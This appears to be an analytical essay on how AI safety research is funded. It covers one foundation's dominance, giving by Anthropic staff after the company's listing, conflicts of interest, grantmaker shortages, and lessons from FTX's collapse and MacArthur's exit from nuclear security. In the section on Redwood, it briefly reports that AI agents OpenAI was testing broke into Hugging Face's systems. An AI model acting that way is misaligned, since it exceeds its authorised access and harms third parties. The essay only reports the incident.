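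A plausible reason is that a company wants to know whether a drug works before it spends heavily on human trials. AI companies also want accurate research on whether a monitoring method catches a misbehaving model. They have much less interest in accurate research on whether they should delay releasing a model, so their sponsorship of that research is more worrying.

### One donor's share

Sponsorship studies compare researchers' answers to similar questions, so they cannot show which questions nobody asked. In AI safety, one foundation has had a great deal of influence over which questions get asked. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd (2024) estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Todd co-founded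 the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

According to Todd, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, outreach to high school students, and organisations from the rationality community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Lightcone. He guessed that these groups, and others that Good Ventures did not fully fund, had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. He estimated that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants in the fund's 2024 round.

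The foundation said that the areas it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. A small change for a dominant donor can therefore remove most of the money from a line of research. Moskovitz said in a public discussion that he had limited time and energy to defend work he was less convinced by, and that some unusual topics had drawbacks for the wider movement. When Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, told him that the decisions were making other people more cautious, Moskovitz agreed that they had a chilling effect but said he had not intended it.

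Some of the exclusions did not last. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and to funding more right-of-centre policy groups. Lightcone now helps distribute some of Moskovitz's own money through Lightcone Commons. But a researcher who left a subject in 2024 because the funding ended may not have been able to return a year later.

Coefficient Giving itself argues in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that other donors can correct its blind spots, and it admits that it was slow to see how much advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety work. It claims that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures won't fund some of the best ones. Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors to advise, so this estimate warrants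 some caution.

Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. This gives other donors unusual leverage. If a group accepts at most a share s of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from elsewhere allows it to accept this much more:

s / (1 − s)

If a group limits Good Ventures' share of its budget to one half, each dollar from other donors lets it accept one dollar from Good Ventures. If the limit is one third, each outside dollar lets it accept 50 cents. The group gains independence only if it keeps to the limit when outside money is scarce, which means turning down money it could have spent. Todd reported that groups able to get Good Ventures money often took about 80 per cent of their budgets from it.

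By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient supplied $409 million of the $566 million that the listed funders gave in 2025, or 72 per cent. Coefficient's share is expected to fall to 54 per cent of $1.85 billion in 2026, or 62 per cent if the OpenAI Foundation's uncertain $250 million is excluded. These shares are rough because the funders' totals overlap.

The number of funders says little about concentration when one is so large. Economists often square each funder's share p, add up the squares and divide one by the total, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated:

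N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

For Manifund's list, N was about 1.8 in 2025 and would be about 3.0 in 2026, although the list has 13 names. The true figure is probably lower, since some of these funders spend Moskovitz's money or exchange advice with Coefficient. The essay *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big* considers a similar problem in global health. The charity evaluator GiveWell is less of a counterweight to Coefficient than it might seem, because Coefficient has passed about $1 billion of its own grantmaking to GiveWell. Similarly, a new AI safety donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations adds another source of money without adding an independent judgment about what to fund.

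### Money from people who build AI

Staff at AI companies are the most likely source of new donations on a comparable scale, above all those at Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Critics worry that these donors will favour technical research over campaigns to restrain the companies, and that groups they fund will soften their criticism of the companies.

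Critics argue that donors can influence research without giving orders. People who joined Anthropic mostly believe that a safety-minded company should build advanced AI and that researchers can solve alignment. They will naturally give to groups whose work makes sense on those assumptions, such as laboratories that develop better tests. A group that wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful systems is asking these donors to accept that their careers may be doing harm. Over time, the critics fear, groups that share the donors' assumptions will grow and hire, while those that want to stop development will shrink.

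Recipients also acquire a financial interest in the value of AI companies. Suppose an advocacy group gets $10 million a year from donors who each give a fixed share of their Anthropic wealth. If the group successfully campaigns for a law that cuts Anthropic's value by 10 per cent, it loses about $1 million a year. Stan says independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a derivative of AI valuations. Chen suspects that longer-standing donors Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI.

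One reply is that a group funded by thousands of employees can turn to others if it offends some of them, whereas a group that loses Good Ventures may have no other funder to turn to. This helps only to the extent that the employees' views differ. By the same formula used for correlated judges, 1,000 donors whose views correlate at just 0.1 are equivalent to about ten donors with independent views. Funding would still be much less concentrated than it is now.

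There is evidence of both shared and divergent views. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But that is a small part of Anthropic's staff. BetaKit reports that several researchers from large AI developers have warned that AI could kill everyone, perhaps within a decade. People who fear this might well fund campaigns against their employers.

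Donors can also let independent grantmakers choose what to fund. That helps if the grantmakers are outside the donors' social circle, but few are. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Even a news outlet that covers the new money depends on an established funder: Transformer discloses in its article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Readers can use the disclosure to judge the article, but they can't know what the outlet would have written with other backers.

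Political giving suggests that a shortage of recipients may narrow the field as much as donors' interests do. Leicht notes in *The Flood* that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of them committed to similar tactics. He cites a 2026 bill by two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, that would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law. In return, it would have overridden many other state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the leading safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan.

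Leicht liked the draft and thinks the group's strategy was a reasonable bet, but he objects that nobody had the money to try the opposite strategy. The episode counts against the simplest version of the worry, since a leading safety group fought hard against something the industry wanted. It also shows a drawback of concentrated funding that is unrelated to company interests, because a policy expert who thought the bargain worth making would have found few safety groups to work for.

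Critics have proposed ways to test this worry. If it is correct, groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest of the field over the next five years. But such groups might also grow slowly because they are badly managed or their ideas are unpopular. It would be more informative to compare groups before and after they accept company-linked money, and to count how often each criticises the donors' employer.

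### Redwood examines OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. Redwood depends on funding from Coefficient Giving. Stan puts the grant at $36 million, which may be one year's share of the two-year total that Coefficient reports.

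This is close to the best arrangement a researcher could ask for. Redwood did not need OpenAI's money to pay its staff, and OpenAI could not punish an unwelcome report by cutting Redwood's budget. A commercial auditor with ten equal clients would risk a tenth of its revenue by offending one, and more if the other nine were scared off. The published reports were unflattering to OpenAI. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

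OpenAI still had influence because it controlled access. A company under investigation can decide whom to invite, which records to hand over and how long the investigators may stay, regardless of who pays them. Redwood may also want to be invited back, which would give it a reason to avoid offending the company. To judge how independent such an investigation was, an outsider would need to know whether the company could edit the report, what material it withheld and whether the investigators could publish without its permission.

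Redwood's funding is also more closely tied to some AI companies than to others. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, in 2021. According to Forbes India, the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. He and Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, partly to dispel the perception of a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit from it personally, but their philanthropy will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. There is no sign that this influenced Redwood's work on OpenAI. Investigating a serious failure at Anthropic, with the same access and freedom to publish, would be a harder test of Redwood's independence.

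### Governments and universities

Public money avoids dependence on AI company shares. In September 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, announced C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. It is building Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor other AI systems that act on their own. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures".

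Nonprofit status protects LawZero from shareholders who want a product to sell, but much less from governments that supply this much money. The announcement shows what those governments hope to get in return. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies, and Canada's AI minister said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". These are ordinary aims for a government and need not distort the research. They could become a problem if, for example, LawZero concluded that Canada should not deploy a system the minister was promoting, or that the best place for its next team was Britain.

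Having two governments as funders helps, since an election in one country would not change both, but how they pay matters more. A government that pays the full sum at the start has little power over later findings, while one that approves funding each year can respond to findings it dislikes by cutting the budget, without giving a reason.

Researchers can also lose their independence to the institution that houses them, as happened at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Donors were willing to fund it, and Open Philanthropy committed more than £10 million in 2018. But the Faculty of Philosophy imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring in 2020, so the institute could not replace researchers who left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

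The institute's former staff blamed growing bureaucratic friction. The university has never fully explained its reasons in public, and the donors could not overrule it. But a university also provides students, libraries, a respected name and, for some staff, tenure. A donor who wants these benefits could ask for an agreement that requires the university to give a year's notice before closing a centre or freezing its hiring, and that lets unspent money move with the researchers to another institution. LawZero instead began inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and is now a separate organisation.

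### What the law lets donors pay for

Tax law can also create a bias towards technical work. American private foundations, such as Good Ventures, may not pay for election campaigns and face a penalty tax if they earmark a grant for lobbying. They can, however, give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, or fund the parts of a project that don't involve lobbying. If a policy project costs $1 million, including $200,000 for lobbying, a foundation can contribute up to $800,000 without risking the tax.

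Many charities that receive tax-deductible gifts choose to limit their lobbying by a fixed scale, which allows them to spend 20 per cent of their first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next and 5 per cent of everything above that, up to $1 million a year. For a charity that spends $5 million:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000 = $400,000, or 8% of its spending

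A charity that spends $50 million can put at most 2 per cent of it, or $1 million, towards lobbying. It can use up to a quarter of that allowance to urge the public to contact legislators. Policy research can reach a view on a particular bill without counting as lobbying, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not tell readers to press for a law.

Other nonprofits, called 501(c)(4) organisations, may lobby without limit, but their donors get no tax deduction. Individuals can support them freely and can also give to campaigns. The rules therefore leave much of the funding for lobbying to rich people willing to forgo a deduction, and in AI safety many of them work for AI companies. Funding more technical research than lobbying is not, by itself, evidence that a foundation wants to protect the industry.

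### Comparing the safeguards

Each common safeguard blocks some kinds of influence and leaves others open.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders, none dominant | One donor closing a group because of its findings | Funders who share advisers or opinions |
| Published grant agreement | Secret rights to edit or block a report | Researchers who guess what would displease a funder |
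| Firewall between grants and investments | A funder profiting from favourable research | Friendships and shared beliefs |
| Blind pool | A donor rewarding or punishing particular groups | Outsiders not knowing who paid |

Some evidence from medicine supports mixing funders. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of trials funded by industry and other sources. The two groups of trials may have tested different kinds of treatment, so mixed funding may not explain the whole gap. Publishing the full trial protocol was not linked to fewer favourable results, which suggests that openness about methods, though useful, probably can't replace independent money.

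In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR AI says that a diverse funding base helps it stay independent while it works with leading AI companies. It names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund, but does not say how much each gave. If one of five funders provided 80 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, the concentration formula would give only 1.5 equal funders.

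Savings make diversification more useful. Suppose a group holds half a year's spending in reserve and loses a donor who provides 80 per cent of its income. The reserve covers the gap for seven and a half months. If the donor provided 40 per cent, the reserve would last fifteen months, which is long enough to look for a replacement without having to win back the donor who left.

Firewalls address conflicts of interest that arise from a funder's own investments. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the foundation will receive the shares Coefficient acquires when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies. This is stricter than Moskovitz and Tuna's treatment of their Anthropic stake, because the proceeds leave Coefficient's control and pay for mosquito nets. Coefficient's staff may still be glad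 to see a malaria charity do well, but a rise in the shares no longer increases the budget they manage.

Manifund reports that Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. The foundation has more than a dozen donors, and none dominates. The donation rule is easy to check and removes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but if every funder adopted it, the field would have to refuse most of its likely new money.

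A blind pool would let AI company staff give without such a ban. Donors pay into a fund, independent trustees choose the grants, and neither donors nor grantees learn whose money went where. A group could then criticise Anthropic without knowing whether Anthropic's staff had paid for its report, though in a field this small, people might guess who the donors were. Policy groups also often need to show where their money comes from. Coefficient Giving says that right-of-centre groups benefit from identifiably right-of-centre funders and European groups from European ones, so it usually advises donors separately instead of pooling their money.

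A pool could meet part of this objection by publishing the full list of its donors and the total from each company's staff, without linking donors to grants. Legislators could then see that a think tank had taken money from a fund with many Anthropic donors, but the think tank still could not tell which donors to please. The trustees who run the pool would need secure terms of office and a ban on taking jobs at the companies for some years afterwards, because donors would otherwise exert their influence through them.

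## Can billions of dollars a year be given away well, and what if they stop?

Trustees of a blind pool would still have to find enough good work to fund. People at Anthropic may soon have more to give than all of AI safety's current funders combined. Most of that wealth is in shares they can't sell yet, and its value has changed by tens of billions of dollars in a week.

### Pledged, sellable and granted

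Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The first trades, at $111.50, valued it at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

The table values each block of charitable shares at the $83 offer price.

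| Money | Value at $83 a share | What must happen before a charity can spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112B | The founders wait out a lock-up of up to a year, then decide when and to whom to give |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Anthropic sets a timetable and chooses recipients |
| Staff pledges and the company's matching shares | about $66B | The staff lock-up ends, and someone decides on grants |

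A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after a listing. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days, so many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer staff pledge.

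The founders' pledge is the largest sum and the least certain. In its listing documents, Anthropic calls the seven promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders would not have to give up power to keep their promises, because each could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how to vote the founders' controlling share (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

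Very little of the money has reached recipients. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. It has also committed $400 million, none of it for AI safety research, to Bay Area nonprofits, research on jobs, and a fellowship that places early-career workers at charities. The first $500,000 for the Bay Area went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme.

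The founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, which were worth $79 billion at the last private price before the listing. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. If the founders had kept all their shares, the value of their pledge rose from $100 billion to $165 billion in those eight days, so a charity could not have relied on either figure to plan its budget.

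### Forty billion dollars a year

The most quoted forecast of the new giving comes from Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he mentioned roughly $40 billion a year. He was working from a model by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets:

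$370 billion × 10% a year = $37 billion a year

Fortune (2026) puts American charitable giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion, so the new money would add about 6 per cent to that total. Berger compared it to four or five Gates Foundations.

The calculation's figures for assets and spending rate could both be too high. OpenAI had not listed by the time Anthropic did. A spending rate of 10 per cent is twice what the law requires of private foundations, and donor-advised funds have no minimum. At 5 per cent, the same assets would produce $18.5 billion a year. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks AI's dangers and promise should make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones, but says few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth.

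The forecast also covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. AI safety would receive $5 billion a year if it got an eighth of the $40 billion, and $925 million if it got a twentieth of the $18.5 billion. The lower sum is about half of what Manifund expected the field's listed funders to give in 2026. The higher sum is almost three times Manifund's estimate, and would strain every method of giving the field now uses.

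### How many grantmakers would $5 billion need?

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators, who were handling more than $140 million in grants that year.

$140 million / 3 = about $47 million per investigator

$5 billion / $46.7 million = 107 investigators

Estimates put the number of full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide at about 50. In May 2026, Muehlhauser expected a new recruit at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away $5 billion a year would take between 50 and 167 people.

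Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, reported that the team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 as its headcount tripled, while impact per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, the team had been leaving good projects unfunded because it had too few staff.

Outsiders have almost no way to check this. The people who chose the grants also judged them, and many of the 2025 projects had barely started. Even perfect measurement would struggle to detect a decline. Suppose a team makes 50 equal grants each year, and their value per dollar varies so widely that its standard deviation is twice the average:

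Typical error in one year's average: 2 / √50 = 28%

Typical error in the difference between two years: √2 × 28% = 40%

That noise could easily hide a fall of a third. Coefficient could get better evidence by asking outside researchers to rate a mix of grants from both years without telling them which year each came from. Even a good result would be weak evidence about the next $5 billion, because the easiest projects to find may already have funding.

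### The argument of May 2026

In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser argued that hiring one fewer person usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. When a strong candidate turned down a job, Coefficient often hired nobody instead.

Scott Alexander found this hard to reconcile with what he saw. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which sometimes employs him as a temporary recommender. Its recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He wrote that either this is easy and works, in which case Coefficient could do it too, or it is hard and the fund should stop.

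The hours support part of his case. The fund's 2025 round had twelve recommenders and distributed $34.9 million. If each worked the 30 hours the fund has said it expects, they spent about 10 hours per million dollars. Three Coefficient investigators who each work 2,000 hours to distribute $140 million spend about 43 hours per million. The gap would shrink if recommenders worked three times as long as expected, as some do. The count also omits work that benefits the fund, such as early screening by its regrantors and past investigations of well-known groups by Coefficient and others.

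Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient likes can still lack money because it wants other funders, because its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or because Coefficient funded it recently or has not yet had time to look at it again. He also said the new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and "active grantmaking", which means identifying a missing project and recruiting someone to start it. As far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund only responds to applications.

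So the two men were partly discussing different jobs. Alexander's argument works well for established groups that can grow, but part-time recommenders who read applications cannot fund an organisation that doesn't exist yet. As an easy improvement for the established groups, one commenter suggested that Coefficient could tell the fund which applicants it liked but had no time to assess.

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that there was a shortage at all. He estimated 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and 50 grantmakers:

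1,400 / 50 = 28 workers per grantmaker

If a typical organisation has about ten workers, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organisations. The number would be even lower because many of the workers are employed by AI companies or governments and don't need grants.

A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that Abramovitch had chosen the wrong comparison. Because grantmakers also bring people into the field, the grantmaker said, the relevant number is how many people could work in AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch replied that this could include almost anyone. He argued that if funders have more money than good projects, some grantmakers should perhaps leave and start projects themselves.

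His ratio does show that existing staff don't have too many grants to supervise, but not how many new organisations another grantmaker would create. Aaron Scher, who joined the discussion in July, saw this as the central question and said he had seen no evidence that justified confidence in active grantmaking. Coefficient says it has had strong success with this approach. The dispute would be easier to settle if grantmakers published how many of their searches for founders produced a working organisation and how many staff hours each search took.

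Readers also asked whether Coefficient was creating the shortage by being too selective. It had extended its application deadline because it had too few applications, but more than 1,500 people had applied, according to a later rejection email that a commenter posted. Muehlhauser said Coefficient can take on only as many people as its managers have time for, and that hiring below its standard would use up too much of that time. One reader suggested hiring more managers. Another suggested giving people small budgets at first and larger ones if they chose well, so that Coefficient could judge them on real decisions before employing them.

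### Would quicker decisions be better?

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient was hiring rather than investigating each grant less thoroughly. Hazell replied that he thought AI safety funders were already less demanding than they had been a year earlier.

Suppose an investigator spends 2,000 hours a year investigating grants of $2 million each. A full investigation takes 100 hours, and a light one takes 25. Suppose also that a dollar granted after a light investigation does 70 per cent as much good on average as one granted after a full investigation, because more of the grants turn out to be mistakes.

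Full investigations: 20 grants, $40 million, worth 40 × 1.0 = 40

Light investigations: 80 grants, $160 million, worth 160 × 0.7 = 112

Under full investigation, the other $120 million stays in the account. If each of those dollars eventually does w times as much good as a fully investigated dollar does today, the total is 40 + 120w. The light approach is better when

40 + 120w < 112, so w < 0.6

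A funder short of staff should keep its standards if it expects to hire enough people next year and thinks the money will be just as useful then. If it expects the same shortage every year, it should lower them, because much of the money it holds back may never be spent well. Light investigation suits software and fellowships better than work on pathogens, where a bad grant can spread a dangerous method and do harm rather than just waste money.

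### Placing more money with the same staff

Funders can also choose methods that take less work per dollar. The table compares several ways to give away $100 million, using invented but plausible figures.

| Method | Assumed work | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Find founders for 50 new organisations | 300 hours each | 15,000 |
| Assess 100 proposals for $1 million each | 60 hours each | 6,000 |
| Assess the same proposals on standard terms | 40 hours each | 4,000 |
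| Give 200 regrantors $500,000 each | 20 hours to choose each one, and 100 hours of that person's time | 24,000 |
| Renew five grants at $20 million each | 150 hours each | 750 |
| Offer one prize | 1,500 hours to write rules and 3,000 to judge | 4,500 |

For comparison, Coefficient's three investigators spent about 4,300 hours for each $100 million in 2025.

Larger renewals save the most labour. Coefficient gave well over $100 million to Redwood and Epoch, two groups it already knew. But renewals do not fill the field's gaps, and a small organisation that receives five times its previous budget may hire badly.

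Standard terms save less, but they work for new applicants too. One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay pointed out that a grant's legal and administrative work depends little on its size. A funder could use the same contract, overhead rule and short report for every ordinary grant, and negotiate only the unusual ones. Manifund (2025) also complains in a talk outline that grants are slow, restrictive and based on a project's costs instead of its value.

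Regranting takes the most hours of any method in the table, but the funder's own staff work only 4,000 of them. The rest come from people who have other jobs and may already know the applicants, so their hours are easier to find than a full-time grantmaker's.

The work of running a prize or purchase commitment depends more on the number of entries than on the amount of money. A sponsor that raises a prize from $20 million to $100 million doesn't have to rewrite the rules. This makes such pull funding attractive for large sums, but only for results that judges can recognise.

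### When the money runs ahead of the researchers

More grantmakers cannot help if there are too few people to do the work. At $300,000 a year per researcher, including a computing budget, $5 billion a year would pay for almost 17,000 researchers. Even if the true number of researchers is twice Abramovitch's figure of 1,400, the field would have to grow about sixfold.

If it cannot grow that fast, new money partly raises the price of the people already in it. Suppose 1,000 researchers cost $300 million a year, and donors double the budget. Higher pay attracts another 400 people:

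Average cost: $600 million / 1,400 = $429,000

Cost of each additional researcher: $300 million / 400 = $750,000

The funder would see an average cost of $429,000 per researcher, but each new researcher would have cost it $750,000, because about $129 million of the extra $300 million would have gone on higher pay for existing researchers. Some of them might otherwise have left for an AI company, so the money spent on raises isn't entirely wasted.

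Other causes have simpler ways to absorb a windfall. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, and one of its main constraints is that recipients need mobile phones. KSL reports that GiveDirectly has secured investment to build a supply chain for them. AI safety's nearest equivalent is computing power, which a funder can buy in bulk. But computers are useless without researchers to use them, so funders have to pay to train researchers first. A funder that wants to spend $5 billion well in 2029 may need to pay for many more trainees in 2027.

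### What happened when FTX failed

The field has already lost a large funder without warning. When the FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, it said it hoped to give at least $100 million that year and might give up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments across several causes, and by September about $160 million. Its money came from FTX and the people who ran FTX, chiefly Sam Bankman-Fried.

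On 10 November the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to pay many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some recipients had received nothing, while others had received a first instalment and had already hired people because they expected the second.

Recipients who already had the money risked having to give it back. American bankruptcy law lets an administrator sue to recover gifts made in the two years before a filing if the giver was insolvent at the time, whether or not the recipient knew anything was wrong. This is called a clawback, and state laws can reach further back. An honest supplier can defend itself by showing that it gave something of equal value in return, but a charity that received a gift usually can't.

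Even groups that nobody had sued didn't know whether they could safely spend the money in their accounts. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that then housed 80,000 Hours and other projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required.

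Other funders could not simply replace the lost money. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply, but it also paused many new commitments while it reconsidered its standards. Meta shares, the original source of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, had just fallen to about a quarter of their 2021 peak. More people therefore competed for less money. People who had left secure jobs because funding looked plentiful were in the worst position, and nobody seems to have counted how many there were.

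### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

A funder can also leave a field while it still has plenty of money. The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago, which has an endowment of several billion dollars, had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s and in some recent years supplied roughly a third to a half of the field's private funding. In 2021 it announced that it would leave after a final set of grants running to about 2023. Its evaluators had found that its main programme, on the materials used to make nuclear weapons, was unlikely to reach its goal.

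MacArthur had good reason to drop a strategy that was not working, and it gave recipients about two years to finish projects, let contracts expire and approach other donors. But few other foundations were interested, and the field shrank. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while the last grants were still running, and the risk of nuclear war was soon back in the news. MacArthur had judged whether its own programme was working, which is a different question from how much nuclear expertise governments would need.

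Safer investments would have protected many of FTX's recipients but not MacArthur's, because MacArthur had plenty of money and stopped funding them when its strategy changed. A researcher who depends on one donor can lose all their funding this way, so notice periods and other funders matter even when the donor's wealth is secure.

### Why AI fortunes could fall together

The danger in an AI crash is that many donors would become poorer on the same day. Unlike FTX's collapse, a crash would probably not lead to clawbacks, because shareholders whose shares have fallen are usually still solvent.

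Suppose ten donors each have a 10 per cent chance of losing most of their wealth in a given year. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that five or more suffer this loss in the same year is about 1 in 600. If they all own shares that rise and fall together, the chance is 1 in 10. AI safety funding is closer to the second case, because Anthropic's staff, the OpenAI Foundation and several older donors are all exposed to the same industry.

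When a company has high fixed costs, a small shortfall in revenue can cause a large fall in profit. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. A hypothetical company that had committed to spend $900 billion, and expected $1.1 trillion in revenue over the life of its contracts, would expect to keep $200 billion. If revenue were 10 per cent lower and it still had to pay its suppliers, it would keep only $90 billion, less than half of what it expected.

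How much a crash would harm AI safety depends on its cause. If AI progress stalls, donors lose money, but the danger may also decrease for a while. If a rival overtakes Anthropic, its staff have less to give while AI remains just as dangerous. If an accident caused by an AI system leads governments to restrict AI companies, safety research may lose funding just as politicians start asking for that research.

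### Reserves, staged growth and early sales

A rapidly growing organisation has to keep adding to its reserves. A group that spends $10 million a year and holds $5 million can survive for six months without income. If a new donor triples its budget to $30 million, the same $5 million lasts two months. The group needs another $10 million to cover six months again, so a grant for growth should include money for reserves.

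Groups could save less in total by sharing a reserve if their emergencies came at different times. Ten groups that each need $5 million in an emergency would have to save $50 million separately, but a common fund of $15 million could rescue any three. In an AI crash, however, all ten would apply at once. The shared reserve would therefore have to be larger, and its managers should not invest it in AI shares.

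An organisation that grows in stages has less to undo if its funding falls. It can limit permanent hiring to what its steadier donors would support, and spend the rest of a windfall on computing time, equipment and fellowships with a fixed end date. Good researchers may refuse temporary posts, but a funder can reduce this problem by paying for a whole fellowship at the start instead of in yearly instalments.

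Donors can protect recipients more directly by selling shares early. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of AI shares and promises $100 million a year for five years.

| | Donor keeps all the shares | Donor sells $500M and buys short-term government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Shares fall by 80% before the first payment | $200M left, enough for two of the five years | All five years covered, and $100M left in shares |
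| Shares double before the first payment | $2B | $1.5B |

The table ignores tax and interest. The donor who sells gives up $500 million in the good case to keep the promise in the bad one. A donor can sell now and give later, so the choice to sell is separate from the choice of when to spend. American charities can generally sell donated shares without paying tax on the gain, so donors who give shares instead of cash lose less to tax.

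Lock-ups delay this remedy for most of Anthropic's staff until spring 2027, and for the founders possibly until the following autumn. Some holders can sell earlier. According to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026), up to 303 million more shares become available for sale on 15 December 2026. Until donors can sell, they could make firm promises only of money they hold elsewhere and describe the rest as a hope. A recipient deciding whether to hire can ask how much of a promised grant the donor already has in cash or bonds.
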